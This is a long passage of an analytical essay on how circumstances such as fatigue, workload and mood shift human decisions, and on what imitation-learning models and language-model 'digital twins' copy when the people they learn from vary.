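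It remains unclear how the order of the cases was set. Danziger and colleagues wrote that it depended on when lawyers arrived, but officials told the later team that the prison service set it at random. Outsiders can't easily check which account is right, because the researchers had to promise the courts not to distribute the new data. Order probably had some effect in these hearings, but an effect as large as the original estimate is unlikely.

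Evidence from other courts is weaker. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026) lists a study of 39,157 American arraignments (a defendant's first hearing before a judge) that found small and inconsistent effects on release. Meier and colleagues cite research on asylum judges that found the opposite of the parole pattern, with earlier applicants less likely to succeed.

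### Decision fatigue in medicine

Decision fatigue is the idea that making repeated decisions wears people down and pushes them towards easier choices. Allan and colleagues found a pattern like this among the Scottish helpline nurses. The odds of a same-day referral rose by 5.5% with each call since a nurse's last break. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so for a nurse who refers 77.9% of callers, one more call raises the rate to about 78.8%. Over the two hours between breaks, the odds rose by 49%. But neither the number of calls since the start of the shift nor the time since then made a significant difference. If fatigue explains the pattern, a short break must remove nearly all of the fatigue, even late in the day.

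The same idea has predicted different behaviour in other jobs. Eight surgeons at a Swedish orthopaedic clinic booked an operation for 40.2% of the patients they saw early in a shift and 21.7% of those they saw near its end, according to Linköping University (2019). Tired judges are supposed to refuse, tired nurses to refer, and tired surgeons to operate less. Each can be described as the easy or safe choice, but if the surgeons had booked more operations late in their shifts, someone could probably have explained that by fatigue too.

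Two of the surgeons' researchers, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, later helped to design a stricter test on Swedish telephone nurses, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*. It was a registered report, which means that a journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. They couldn't then choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. They reasoned that thinking takes more effort when a nurse is tired, so she will learn less from each caller and rely more on what she expects. They made two predictions:

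- A tired nurse more often gives the level of urgency that she usually gives for that type of complaint.
- A tired nurse rates calls as more urgent on average, because that is the safe choice if she hasn't ruled out something serious.

The researchers compared tired nurses with fresh ones during the afternoon hours when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls. Those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about 4. Both groups took calls from the same queue, and which nurse a caller reached was close to random. The researchers also compared calls shortly before and after breaks in busy periods.

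In each main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor above 22). Someone who had thought the two equally likely beforehand would then put the chance of an effect at about 4% or less.

However, a Bayes factor depends on the effect sizes assumed under the rival hypothesis. The researchers used a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 for the possible effects, although their urgency scale ran only from 0 to 4. Assuming such large effects makes a small one look like no effect. In the test with the factor of 22, the tired nurses' ratings were 0.071 of a level higher, with a standard error of 0.038. If we instead expect effects of around 0.28 of a level, the size the study was designed to detect, the same data give a factor of about 1.4 in favour of an effect of fatigue, which is hardly evidence either way.

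The data are consistent with nurses' ratings being anywhere from no higher to about a seventh of a level higher after six hours of work. Calls before breaks received slightly lower ratings than calls after them, the opposite of the prediction. The Scottish effect is about 0.22 standard deviations from just after one break to just before the next, while the Swedish data on breaks are consistent with an effect of at most 0.02. The Swedish comparison averaged several calls on each side of a break, so it would have captured only part of a gradual rise, but even a third of the Scottish effect would be well above that limit. The researchers inferred breaks from gaps between calls, and nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork. The nurses also used software that guided them through symptoms, which may have kept their ratings steady.

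The Swedish data show how easily a pattern can be mistaken for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at six in the evening and 21.1% at midnight. The researchers attribute this mainly to changes in who calls and to the opening hours of local clinics, which are part of the situation the nurses respond to.

The same problem affects *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), which analysed two million visits to 317 doctors in Israeli military clinics. The share of visits that ended in sick leave fell from 12.4% at 8 a.m. to 8.0% at 4 p.m. Referrals to emergency departments rose during the morning, dipped after lunch and rose again. Gutman and colleagues attribute these trends to fatigue, but soldiers who wake up ill may come early. Antibiotic prescriptions for colds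 and similar infections showed no consistent trend, although earlier research had found that doctors prescribe more of them as the day goes on.

Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, collected 82 publications and found that 45% of quantitative tests showed a significant effect. If fatigue never mattered and all the tests were sound, only about 5% would have been significant. But comparing different hours of the day can give significant results without any fatigue, and so can choosing among many possible analyses. Maier and colleagues also found that researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly, so we can't infer from the 45% how often it occurs.

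### Being busy and being tired

A doctor can be overloaded without being tired. Fatigue builds up over hours of work and fades with rest. Momentary load depends on how much she is dealing with at the moment, so it can be high in her first hour and low in her last. The Swedish nurses took one call at a time, so the study tested the effect of accumulated work and provided little evidence about momentary load.

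Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, studied doctors' momentary load in the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco. They predicted how much work each patient would need from what staff knew on arrival, such as the complaint, vital signs and the triage nurse's score. They measured a doctor's load at any moment as the total predicted work for her other patients over the previous 90 minutes. They compared each doctor with herself at busier and quieter moments, accounting for her load earlier in the shift, the hour and the time since her shift began. Patients arrived unpredictably, and which doctor they saw was close to random.

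The same doctor was 28% more likely to admit the same kind of patient to hospital when her load was in its highest tenth than in its lowest. For example, a doctor who admitted 20% of such patients at her quietest would admit about 26% at her busiest. The extra patients she admitted were healthier than those doctors usually admit, and higher load had no effect on how many patients returned to hospital within 30 days.

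Load also changed how doctors investigated an illness. They ordered 9% more diagnostic tests in the busiest fifth of their time than in the quietest fifth, including 19% more of the common tests but 16% fewer of the rare ones, which are usually aimed at a particular diagnosis. Load had no effect on orders for medication, which require less thought. Handel and colleagues conclude that busy doctors use tests as a substitute for thinking.

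The figure for admissions may be too high. It uses the doctor's highest load during a patient's stay, and a longer stay is more likely to include a busy spell. If patients who stay longer are also sicker in ways the triage score misses, some of the extra admissions would have happened anyway. The results on test ordering avoid this problem because they use the doctor's load at the time of the order.

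As with the hurried seminary students, it is debatable whether workload is a circumstance. A full room next door doesn't make the patient any sicker, but it does put other demands on the doctor's time, and admitting someone she hasn't had time to assess may be sensible. If so, she could be following a fixed policy that takes her other patients' needs into account. Either way, an imitator would need to know how busy she was, and a record of one patient's symptoms and treatment won't contain that.

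### Ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues drew on ego depletion, the theory that self-control and deliberate choice use up a limited mental resource. In the usual experiment, some participants do a task that demands self-control while others do an easier one, and then everyone does a second task that requires self-control. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task.

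In 2016 Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis published a test that 23 laboratories had run to a common plan, with a total of 2,142 participants. Glöckner reports that the average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. An earlier analysis of published experiments, which corrected for journals' preference for positive results, had put the effect between −0.10 and 0.25.

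Choudhury and Saravanan write that other preregistered tests have also failed, and that theorists now talk about changes in motivation and attention instead of a resource that runs out. The laboratory tasks are much shorter than a judge's morning, so these results don't rule out an effect from longer work. But they remove the main theoretical reason to expect a large one, and a mechanism that has almost no effect in 23 laboratories seems unlikely to lower the parole rate from 65% to zero.

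### Judges' moods

Mood might affect judges even if workload does not. A 2018 study by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan found that judges ruled more harshly after their college football team lost. A 2019 study by Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian found that judges were less lenient on hot days, but the legal scholar Holger Spamann has since reanalysed the data and disputes the finding.

The football study has an advantage over comparisons between hours of the day, since the result of a match can hardly affect which cases are already on a court's list. Heat is harder to interpret because hot days come in particular seasons and places, and researchers have to separate the effect of heat from differences in the cases heard in those seasons and places. Researchers also have many choices in how they measure weather, such as whether to use the day's average or maximum temperature and how to define an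 unusual day.

Other researchers have reported that judges are harsher after losing sleep to a clock change, more lenient on a defendant's birthday, and harsher towards defendants who share their initials. Anyone with a large set of dated rulings can compare them with almost anything else that has a date. If researchers tested 20 circumstances that made no difference, each at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result would be 64%. We can't tell from the published findings how many other circumstances researchers tested. Some of these effects may be real, but an imitator shouldn't rely on any of them until someone has replicated it in new data.

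### How large the shifts are

To compare these effects with the inconsistency found on repeated questions, suppose that a person chooses an option with probability p in one circumstance and q in another. If we ask her about the same case once in each circumstance, she will contradict herself with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). That is higher than the average rate for two questions in the same circumstance by exactly (p − q)². Even a noticeable shift therefore adds few contradictions:

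| Decision | Shift in the rate | Extra contradictions per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Parole (Danziger and colleagues), start to end of a session | 65% to near 0% | about 42 |
| Parole (Meier and colleagues), start to end of a session | 60% to 30% | 9 |
| Surgery (Linköping University), early to late in a shift | 40.2% to 21.7% | 3.4 |
| Same-day referral (Allan and colleagues), after to before a break | 75.4% to 82.0% | 0.4 |
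| Sick leave (Gutman and colleagues), 8:00 to 16:00 | 12.4% to 8.0% | 0.2 |

The last column assumes that each study is right about the cause and that the shift is the same for every case. If the whole shift among the Scottish nurses fell on the hardest quarter of calls, it would still add fewer than 2 contradictions per 100 calls. By comparison, with no deliberate change of circumstance, the trainees in Ghana changed 26 of every 100 ratings, and one person's two answers to the same controversial kidney choice differed 17–20% of the time.

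Only the two parole figures in the table, the original and the one from newer data that replaces it, would add a large amount to ordinary inconsistency. The newer figure is also one of the hardest to check. Among the studies in which it was nearly random who faced which circumstances, the Swedish one found little or no effect of hours worked, and the San Francisco one found a moderate effect of momentary load. On the invented baseline of 20%, the San Francisco effect would add only about 0.3 contradictions per 100 patients.

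Small shifts can still matter if they go in the same direction, because they add up over many calls. Random variation in a nurse's decisions hardly changes her monthly total of referrals, since the callers she refers unnecessarily are roughly offset by those she wrongly keeps at home. If the Scottish figures reflect a real effect of time since a break, a thousand people who call just before a nurse's break will receive about 66 more same-day referrals than a thousand similar people who call just after it.

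## What a learner copies when the person it learns from varies

Records of a person's decisions usually describe the situation and what she did, but seldom whether she was hurried, tired or in a bad mood. An imitator therefore usually has to learn without that information.

In an example with invented numbers, a nurse often sees one kind of case and decides each time whether to escalate it to a doctor. She escalates with probability .9 when rested and .5 when hurried. A quarter of her shifts are hurried, regardless of which cases come in, and the records don't show which shifts those are.

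### Learning from the records

The simplest method of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, works like this:

1. Researchers collect pairs (s, a) of a situation and the action the person took in it.
2. A model assigns a probability q(a | s) to every possible action in each situation.
3. For each pair, the model receives a penalty of −log q(a | s), which is large if it gave the person's action a low probability.
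4. The training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty.

*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) derives this penalty from the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence between the person's policy and the model's equals the average penalty plus a constant, so lowering that average brings the model closer to the policy that produced the records.

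Overall, the nurse escalates .75 × .9 + .25 × .5 = 80% of these cases. A model that gives escalation a probability of q has an average penalty of −.8 log q − .2 log(1 − q). This is lowest where its slope, −.8/q + .2/(1 − q), is zero, which is at q = .8. In general, if c is a circumstance missing from the records, a learner with enough data converges on

P(a | s) = the sum, over all c, of P(a | s, c) × P(c)

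This is the marginal distribution, the probabilities of a person's actions averaged over circumstances that nobody recorded. (If hurry were more common with some kinds of case than others, P(c) would become P(c | s).)

The copy escalates 80% of cases, which is too few compared with the nurse when she is rested and far too many compared with her when she is hurried. Its overall total matches hers only while a quarter of her shifts are hurried. If the clinic hired more staff and she never had to hurry, she would escalate 90% of cases, but the copy would still escalate 80%. The copy has the constant probabilities that claim (b) requires, although the nurse does not.

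The difference is larger over a whole shift, because the nurse's lapses cluster in certain shifts, while the copy draws afresh for each case. Suppose ten such cases arrive. The nurse escalates all ten with probability .75 × .9¹⁰ + .25 × .5¹⁰, or about .26. The copy does so with probability .8¹⁰, or about .11. The nurse escalates five or fewer on about one shift in six, and the copy does so on about one in thirty.

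A learner can reproduce the clusters if it also has her earlier decisions from the same shift. After one case that she doesn't escalate, the probability that she is hurried rises from .25 to .625, and the probability that she escalates the next falls from .8 to .65. A copy that adjusts this way escalates all ten cases as often as she does. But it also shifts toward her hurried habits whenever it happens not to escalate its first case, although nothing is hurrying it.

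Some learners predict a number instead of probabilities, and are penalized by the squared distance between the prediction and the person's action. On average that penalty is bias² + noise², and bias is zero when the prediction is the average of the person's actions. Suppose that a doctor calls back in 10 minutes if the nurse escalates a case, which happens 80% of the time, and in four hours otherwise. A learner that can't see whether the nurse escalated does best by predicting the average, .8 × 10 + .2 × 240 = 56 minutes, a delay the doctor never chooses.

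Predicting probabilities avoids this problem only if the model can represent the person's distribution. Sagheb and Losey's robots draw each movement from a bell curve. A bell curve fitted to the nurse's two callback times would have a mean of 56 minutes and a standard deviation of 92 minutes, so more than a quarter of the times drawn from it would be negative.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Researchers often score a copy by how often it agrees with the person, and compare that with how often she agrees with herself when she answers the same question again. If a person answers A with probability .9, two of her answers agree 82% of the time, but a copy that always says A agrees with her 90% of the time. Her agreement with herself is therefore not an upper limit on the copy's score. When there are two answers and she gives the more common one with probability p, a copy that always gives that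 answer scores (2p − 1)(1 − p) higher than a copy that varies as she does. This difference is largest, 12.5 percentage points, at p = .75.

For the nurse, the scores look like this:

| | Share of cases escalated | Chance of escalating all ten in a shift | Agreement with the nurse on one case | Average squared error of its stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse on another shift | 80% | 26% | 68% | – |
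| Copy that escalates with probability .8 | 80% | 11% | 68% | .16 |
| Copy that always escalates | 100% | 100% | 80% | .20 |
| Copy that receives word of hurry and uses .9 or .5 | 80% | 26% | 74% | .13 |

The copy that always escalates agrees with her most often, even though she does not escalate in a fifth of cases. The copy in the last row reproduces both of her rates but scores six points lower on agreement. Anyone choosing between them by agreement would therefore pick the copy that lacks her variation.

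The last column corrects this by scoring each copy's predicted probability that she will escalate. The penalty, called the Brier score, is the squared difference between that probability and what she did (1 for escalating, 0 for not). On average, a copy gets the lowest penalty by predicting her actual probability. The score is calculated one case at a time, so researchers would have to compare whole shifts to test whether a copy clusters its lapses as she does.

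### Methods for noisy demonstrations

Roboticists have worked on this problem because people who teach robots make mistakes. Sagheb and Losey assume that each recorded action is the one the teacher intended plus an error. They show that several methods differ only in which actions the robot learns from and how much weight each action gets:

| Method | Actions it learns from | What gets more weight |
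|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Those on record | Nothing, all count equally |
| Weighted-BC | Those on record | Situations in which the teacher seems expert |
| BCND | Those on record | Actions that the previous round of training made likely |
| Counter-BC | All actions within a distance Δ of those on record | Actions that the current model makes likely |

Behaviour cloning copies a person's behaviour, including her errors. BC-RNN, a variant that Sagheb and Losey also test, does the same but uses the last five states as well as the present one. It could detect the nurse's hurry only if those states contained some sign of it.

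BCND favours the most common action. If its first round is ordinary cloning, it learns that the nurse escalates with probability .8, or odds of 4 to 1. Each further round multiplies the odds by 4, so the probability rises to .94, then .98, and approaches 1. This may be an improvement for the nurse, since she usually escalates when rested. But if she were hurried on 80% of her shifts and escalated only 30% of cases on those, she would escalate 42% overall, and BCND would learn never to escalate. Sagheb and Losey likewise find that, for robots, the method falls short if most of the demonstrations are poor.

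Weighted-BC gives less weight to inconsistent actions, on the assumption that the teacher lacks skill in those situations. In moral decisions, this could down-weight the wrong records, because people are least consistent when the considerations are nearly balanced.

Counter-BC, Sagheb and Losey's method, is designed to infer what the teacher meant to do. Its penalty falls as the model becomes more certain of a single action within distance Δ of the recorded one, and as it gives less probability to actions outside that distance. The model can therefore choose an action the teacher never took if that explains all her demonstrations more simply. The method is ordinary behaviour cloning when Δ is zero, but when Δ is unlimited, any rule that always gives a definite action fits perfectly, however little it resembles the teacher's behaviour.

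They tested these methods with 20 students who drove simulated cars, balanced a pole on a cart and used a joystick to make a robot arm play air hockey. After training on up to 160 seconds of play, the robot hit the puck more often with Counter-BC than with behaviour cloning, Weighted-BC or BCND. In simulations with artificial errors, BCND sometimes did better when the teacher usually made the ideal move and otherwise made a random one, because the most common action was then the right one. When the teacher made no errors, all the methods did about equally well.

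The robots were scored on their success at the task, so playing better than its teacher raised a robot's score. That is reasonable for air hockey, where everyone agrees that the aim is to hit the puck. Nobody can check in the same way what a nurse meant to do with a doubtful case, or which patient someone really wanted to receive a kidney.

Counter-BC also suits movements better than decisions, because a joystick push has other pushes close to it, whereas a case is either escalated or not. Sagheb and Losey acknowledge that their method struggles when a person has good reason to act in different ways. If a teacher sometimes drives round an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, the robot will probably learn only one side. The same would happen if it learned from the travel agent who varies her clients' restaurants on purpose.

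### Simulations of individuals by language models

A language model can simulate someone without being trained on her past decisions. Users put what she has said about herself into the prompt and ask the model to answer as she would. Researchers often call the result a digital twin.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes) and a personality questionnaire, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, the 2024 simulations matched participants' survey answers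 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey.

That 85% is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's agreement with herself. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations that had both a person's interview and her answers to other survey questions matched her answer 72.8% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so the ratio is now 92%. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was right 59.3% of the time, a ratio of 75%. Three of the researchers have founded a company that develops such simulations.

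A simulation could score higher than the people's 79.5%, for the same reason as with the nurse. If a person's two answers are independent and her probabilities don't change, the chance that they match is at most the probability of her usual answer and at least the square of that probability. A simulation that always gave each person's usual answer would therefore score between 79.5% and 89% (the square root of .795). The simulations' 72.8% is 82% to 92% of that highest possible score.

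Park and colleagues also ran the simulations of 200 participants twice with identical settings. The table compares how often each simulation repeated its own answer with how often the same people did after two weeks:

| | Simulation | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions | 95% | 80% |
| Personality questions | 91% | 58% |
| Economic games | 87% | 53% |

Some people may have changed their answers because they changed their minds, but the simulations are probably still much more consistent than the people they represent. In Boerstler and colleagues' kidney studies, for example, most people sometimes departed from their usual answer to controversial cases. A simulation would have to give a probability for each answer to represent that. Park and colleagues did ask the model for probabilities for 200 participants, and scored them.

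In the economic games, a model could score well on accuracy by predicting the same choices for everyone, even though such predictions can't show which participants were generous. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on other participants' interviews, survey answers and game choices. Its average error in the games was .24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with .29 for the prompted simulations and .21 for people's own second round. It did this by predicting the same choices for nearly everyone. A version that received only people's age, sex, race and politics predicted identical choices for every participant and still had an error of .25.

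The prompted simulations varied more but hardly identified the generous participants either. Within each game, the simulations' choices correlated with people's at .11 on average, whereas people's first and second choices correlated at .44. The 2024 results' 66% correlation for the games compared each person's choices across the five games with the simulation's, so a simulation can do well by choosing larger sums in the games where most people do.

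### Digital twins in new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built digital twins, each from one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered mostly new questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring by algorithm and sharing misinformation. Across people, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's averaged .20.

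On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins' answers averaged .748. Random answers scored .629, a model with no information about the person scored .734, and a model with only the person's demographic details scored .746. The five hundred answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy beyond details such as age, income and politics. They did help to rank people, since demographic details alone gave a correlation of .145.

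The twins' answers varied less from person to person than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to the answers of the model with no information than to people's answers. Peng and colleagues compare this to a Bayesian forecast that gives too much weight to its starting assumptions. For example, suppose the nurse escalated 16 of 20 cases, and the model starts by assuming a rate of 50% and gives that assumption as much weight as 20 observed cases. It would estimate her rate at (16 + 10) / 40, or 65%.

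Low variation between twins doesn't by itself show that their builders made a mistake. The best forecasts of people's answers vary less than the answers do, and the ratio of the two standard deviations equals the correlation between forecasts and answers. If that correlation were .20, ideal forecasts would have only a fifth of the spread of the answers. Their low variation would be correct for forecasting, but they would poorly represent how much a population varies.

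The simulations in Park and colleagues' newer results fall between these two uses. On survey questions with ordered answers, the simulations' answers had a correlation of .64 with people's and 87% of their spread. That is roughly a third more spread than ideal forecasts with the same correlation would have, though the comparison is rough because the correlation and the spread are based on different treatments of the answer categories.

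Peng and colleagues also tried several models and settings. They got their best overall results by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words, to zero. The correlation rose from .197 to .232. One would expect this rise if random variation in a twin's answers only adds to its errors, as it does in the nurse's copy.

A smaller study of trust in health care, *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins in Simulating Health Care System* (2025), found the same lack of variation. The digital twins' answers clustered around the middle of the scale, with smaller standard deviations than real people's survey answers.

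Park and colleagues' richer simulations did better on one of these points, agreeing with the person 73% of the time and with a model that had no information about her 64% of the time. Peng and colleagues found the reverse pattern. The difference may be partly because Park and colleagues' questions were closer to the information in the prompt. The interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. Peng and colleagues' studies asked more often about things the person had never discussed, where imitation depends most on knowing her.

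### Exaggerated reactions and the Milgram experiment

A copy that always does what a person would most often do can also exaggerate the effect of a circumstance. Suppose some slight influence lowers the person's probability of helping from .55 to .45. The copy goes from always helping to never helping, so a shift of 10 percentage points becomes one of 100.

Park and colleagues also found exaggerated effects when they repeated five published experiments with simulated participants. The median effect was 4.9 times as large as in people when the simulations were based on interviews and survey answers, and 8.2 times as large when they were based only on demographic details. In an experiment on power and trust, all 513 demographic simulations in one condition chose the same option, and only one of the 539 in the other condition did. Converting the effect size in the usual way gives a gap of at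 most about 16 percentage points among real participants. The researchers attribute a little over a third of the exaggeration in the interview and survey simulations to less variation within each condition, and the rest to larger differences between conditions.

This matters for situationism because simulated people may seem far more influenced by their circumstances than real people are. Researchers may be tempted to use simulations for experiments that ethics committees no longer allow. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) did this with Milgram's obedience experiment, and reported that a language model reproduced its main finding.

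Language models have probably read many accounts of Milgram's results, so a model that matches them may be doing so from memory. Peng and colleagues found a clear example of this with the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment and none in a new one. Changing the details of Milgram's scenario would reduce the risk of recall, but a model might still recognise the design.

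Even if a simulation matched Milgram's 65% obedience rate for the right reasons, it would show no more about how individuals differ than the original rate does. Simulated people mostly repeat their own answers, so a simulated crowd would tend to split into people who always obey and people who never do, even if real people wavered.

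## Which circumstances an imitator should assume

Suppose an imitator has learned, for every situation s and circumstance c, the probability P(action | s, c) that a certain person would take each action. If those probabilities change with c, the imitator can't predict what she would do in s without assuming a circumstance. If nobody chooses one deliberately, the training method determines it by default.

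An invented example shows how much the assumed circumstances can matter. A member of a hospital committee has to decide which of two patients, A and B, gets the only available kidney. The case is close. She chooses A 70% of the time when rested and 40% of the time when hurried, and today she is hurried. The table shows what an imitator would do under different rules, depending on how many of her recorded decisions she made in a hurry.

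| Rule | 60% of records hurried | 70% of records hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A as often as she did on record | A 52% of the time | A 49% of the time |
| Give her most frequent answer | Always A | Always B |
| Assume today's circumstances | A 40% of the time | A 40% of the time |
| Assume she is rested | A 70% of the time | A 70% of the time |
| Report the spread | 70% if rested, 40% if hurried | 70% if rested, 40% if hurried |

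A shift of 30 percentage points is as large as the drop in the newer parole data, but most circumstances seem to have much smaller effects. A shift like the 6.6 points among the Scottish nurses could change her usual answer only if she were already within a few points of 50%. If A were clearly the better choice, every rule would pick A nearly every time. The choice of circumstances therefore matters most in close cases and in situations like Milgram's experiment, where changing the conditions moved the obedience rate by tens of points.

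### Answers taken from the record

By default, an imitator assumes the mix of circumstances in which the person made her recorded decisions. A good argument for this default is that nobody has to judge which of her decisions were the real ones, every record is used, and if the future resembles the past, replacing her with the imitator won't change the total number of each kind of decision.

But the mix reflects her workplace as much as it reflects her. If the same woman had worked at two hospitals, one of them short of staff, imitators trained on the two sets of records would treat patient A differently. Milgram's experiments have no natural mix, because he chose which versions to run. Across the 21 versions that Haslam and colleagues pooled, 43.6% of teachers went to 450 volts. That figure would have been 32.5% if Milgram had run only experiments 2 and 14, and 77.5% if he had run only experiments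 2 and 13.

An imitator that always gives the person's most frequent answer doesn't waver as she does, but its answer still depends on the mix of circumstances in her recorded decisions. In the example, it switches from always choosing A to always choosing B once she has made more than two thirds of those decisions in a hurry. Patients like B then go from never getting the kidney to always getting it, although near that threshold she chooses A and B almost equally often. In Milgram's nearly identical experiments 5 and 6, 65% and 50% of participants obeyed. An imitator that followed the majority would obey in experiment 5 and have no majority to follow in experiment 6.

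When the answers are numbers, an imitator can average them. The average of many people's guesses is usually more accurate than one person's guess, and *The Psychology of Second Guesses* reports a similar, though smaller, benefit from averaging two guesses by the same person. In the best-known test, *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Vul and Pashler asked 428 people trivia questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States (30.5%), then without warning asked them to guess again, according to Scientific American's *Are Three Guesses Better Than One?*

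Of these people, 255 guessed again immediately and 173 guessed again three weeks later. Vul and Pashler found that in both groups, the average of a person's two guesses had a smaller squared error than either guess alone. Their test statistics imply that the gain over the first guess was about 0.14 standard deviations for immediate guesses and 0.30 after three weeks. In a replication with Flemish psychology students, described by Zwaan (2014), averaging also helped both immediately and after a delay, but the gain over the first guess was not significantly larger after the delay.

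If b is a person's lasting error on a question and σ² is the variance of her occasion noise, a single guess has an average squared error of b² + σ². Averaging n guesses with independent noise lowers this to b² + σ²/n, which reduces the error from noise but not from b. If she remembers her first guess and repeats it, averaging doesn't reduce the noise either, which is why a delay between guesses should help.

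Averaging guesses from different people can cancel both parts of the error, as long as the people don't all err in the same direction. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports that in one estimation task, averaging two people's guesses roughly halved the error of a single guess, and averaging ten people's removed about 90% of it. A fitted curve suggests that averaging unlimited guesses from one person would remove only about half. If these are squared errors, b² and σ² were about equal in that task.

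This makes the average attractive to an imitator. It removes what varied with the occasion and keeps b, the lasting tendency that distinguishes this person from others. However, b also includes the effect of any circumstance that was present every time. If she always made her estimates at the end of a long day, the average includes the effect of her tiredness.

The evidence that averages are better also comes from questions with a true answer. A second guess can bring someone closer to 30.5%, but the kidney decision has no true answer to get closer to, and the committee member can't choose a patient halfway between A and B. Milgram tested each person only once, so there are no repeated answers to average.

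People can also improve a second guess by changing how they make it. Boing Boing (2009) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the dates of historical events twice. Simply guessing again helped little. Other participants were told to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to make a new estimate. Averaging their two guesses gave about half the gain of averaging with another person's guess. These second guesses don't sample how the participants would normally answer, because the instructions put them in a new circumstance where they had to argue against themselves.

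The remaining option is to report the spread. This keeps the most information, and it would show the committee that the answer depends on how hurried their colleague is. But it needs many records, because estimating a probability near 50% to within 10 points takes about 96 decisions in each circumstance. The kidney also still has to go to somebody, so whoever receives the report must choose a circumstance. In Milgram's experiments, the spread would include the 2.5% of teachers who continued to the maximum shock when they chose the level themselves and the 92.5% who did so when someone else pressed the switches. Those figures are a useful warning about how much depends on the conditions, but they give little help in deciding what to do.

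### The circumstances of the present case

Taken literally, "what would she do?" means what she would do in the circumstances she is actually in. This is the right reading for a forecast. A lawyer who wants to know how a judge will rule just before lunch tomorrow should allow for the judge's tiredness, if it has any effect. An imitator should also take into account circumstances that carry information, such as a bystander who stays calm because nothing is wrong.

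A machine that acts in someone's place faces a further difficulty, because it doesn't get hungry before lunch or tired during a shift as she does. It could decide as she would at this hour after working the whole shift, but patients would then bear the consequences of fatigue that nobody feels. Or it could decide as she would if she never got tired, but she has never been in that condition, so this is no longer what she would do here and now.

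Hurry is harder to classify than hunger. The San Francisco doctors admitted patients to hospital more readily when they were busy. They may have done so because beds and nurses elsewhere in the department were stretched, which would still be a reason when a machine makes the decision. Or they may have had no time to think, which wouldn't apply to a machine that can attend to many patients at once. An imitator should copy the effect of a circumstance only if the circumstance still gives a reason to act differently, but records of what doctors did rarely show which explanation is right.

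In the kidney case, patient A's chance drops from 70% to 40% if the machine assumes today's hurry. That would be difficult to defend to A's family if the committee member is at home and the machine is deciding for her.

It isn't clear what a machine's present circumstances would be in Milgram's experiment. Part of the experimenter's influence probably came from how awkward it is to refuse someone face to face. A machine that receives typed orders might be most like the teachers who had recorded instructions (37.5% obeyed), those whose experimenter had left a phone number (22.5%), or those with the experimenter in the room (62.5%). Copying the effect of pressure is also dangerous, because if an imitator learns that a person gives in when somebody insists, anyone can steer it by insisting.

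### Favourable conditions

An imitator could also assume that the person is rested, informed and free from pressure. We usually trust someone's judgement because of her knowledge and values, and fatigue and haste interfere with both. She would probably choose this herself, since few doctors want a patient's treatment to depend on when they last had a break.

The records may contain few decisions made in good conditions. In the Scottish helpline data, only six or seven calls per nurse would fall in the first half-hour after a break. A model could instead use all the calls, include the time since the last break as an input, and set that input to zero for predictions. This requires a record of when the breaks were, and it usually also requires assuming that fatigue affects every nurse in about the same way.

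"Favourable" also needs a definition, and Milgram's experiment shows how much depends on it. We could free the teacher from pressure by removing the experimenter's orders and letting him choose the shocks himself, as in experiment 14, where only 1 of 40 went to 450 volts. But the experiment was testing the effect of those orders, so removing them changes the question. Fully informing the teacher would be an even bigger change, because he would know that the learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, and could press every switch with a clear conscience. We would have to tell him enough to judge well without removing his dilemma, and we can't decide how much to tell him without a view about what his decision ought to depend on.

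Rest and information may not settle the kidney decision. The committee member still chooses B 30% of the time when she is rested. Participants in Boerstler and colleagues' studies also departed from their usual answers in controversial cases, with no sign of being rushed. Boerstler and colleagues point out that people's true moral preferences might be changing, or that temporary moods and unrecorded influences might be affecting their answers. Better conditions would remove the moods and some of the influences, but would not stop the preferences from changing.

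### Normal light and normal pressure

A defender of fixed policies can reply that ordinary properties depend on conditions too, and nobody doubts that they exist. A ripe tomato looks black under green light, but it is still red, because "red" roughly means looking red to people with normal sight in daylight. A wine glass packed in foam would survive a fall, but it is still fragile, because it would break if dropped in ordinary surroundings.

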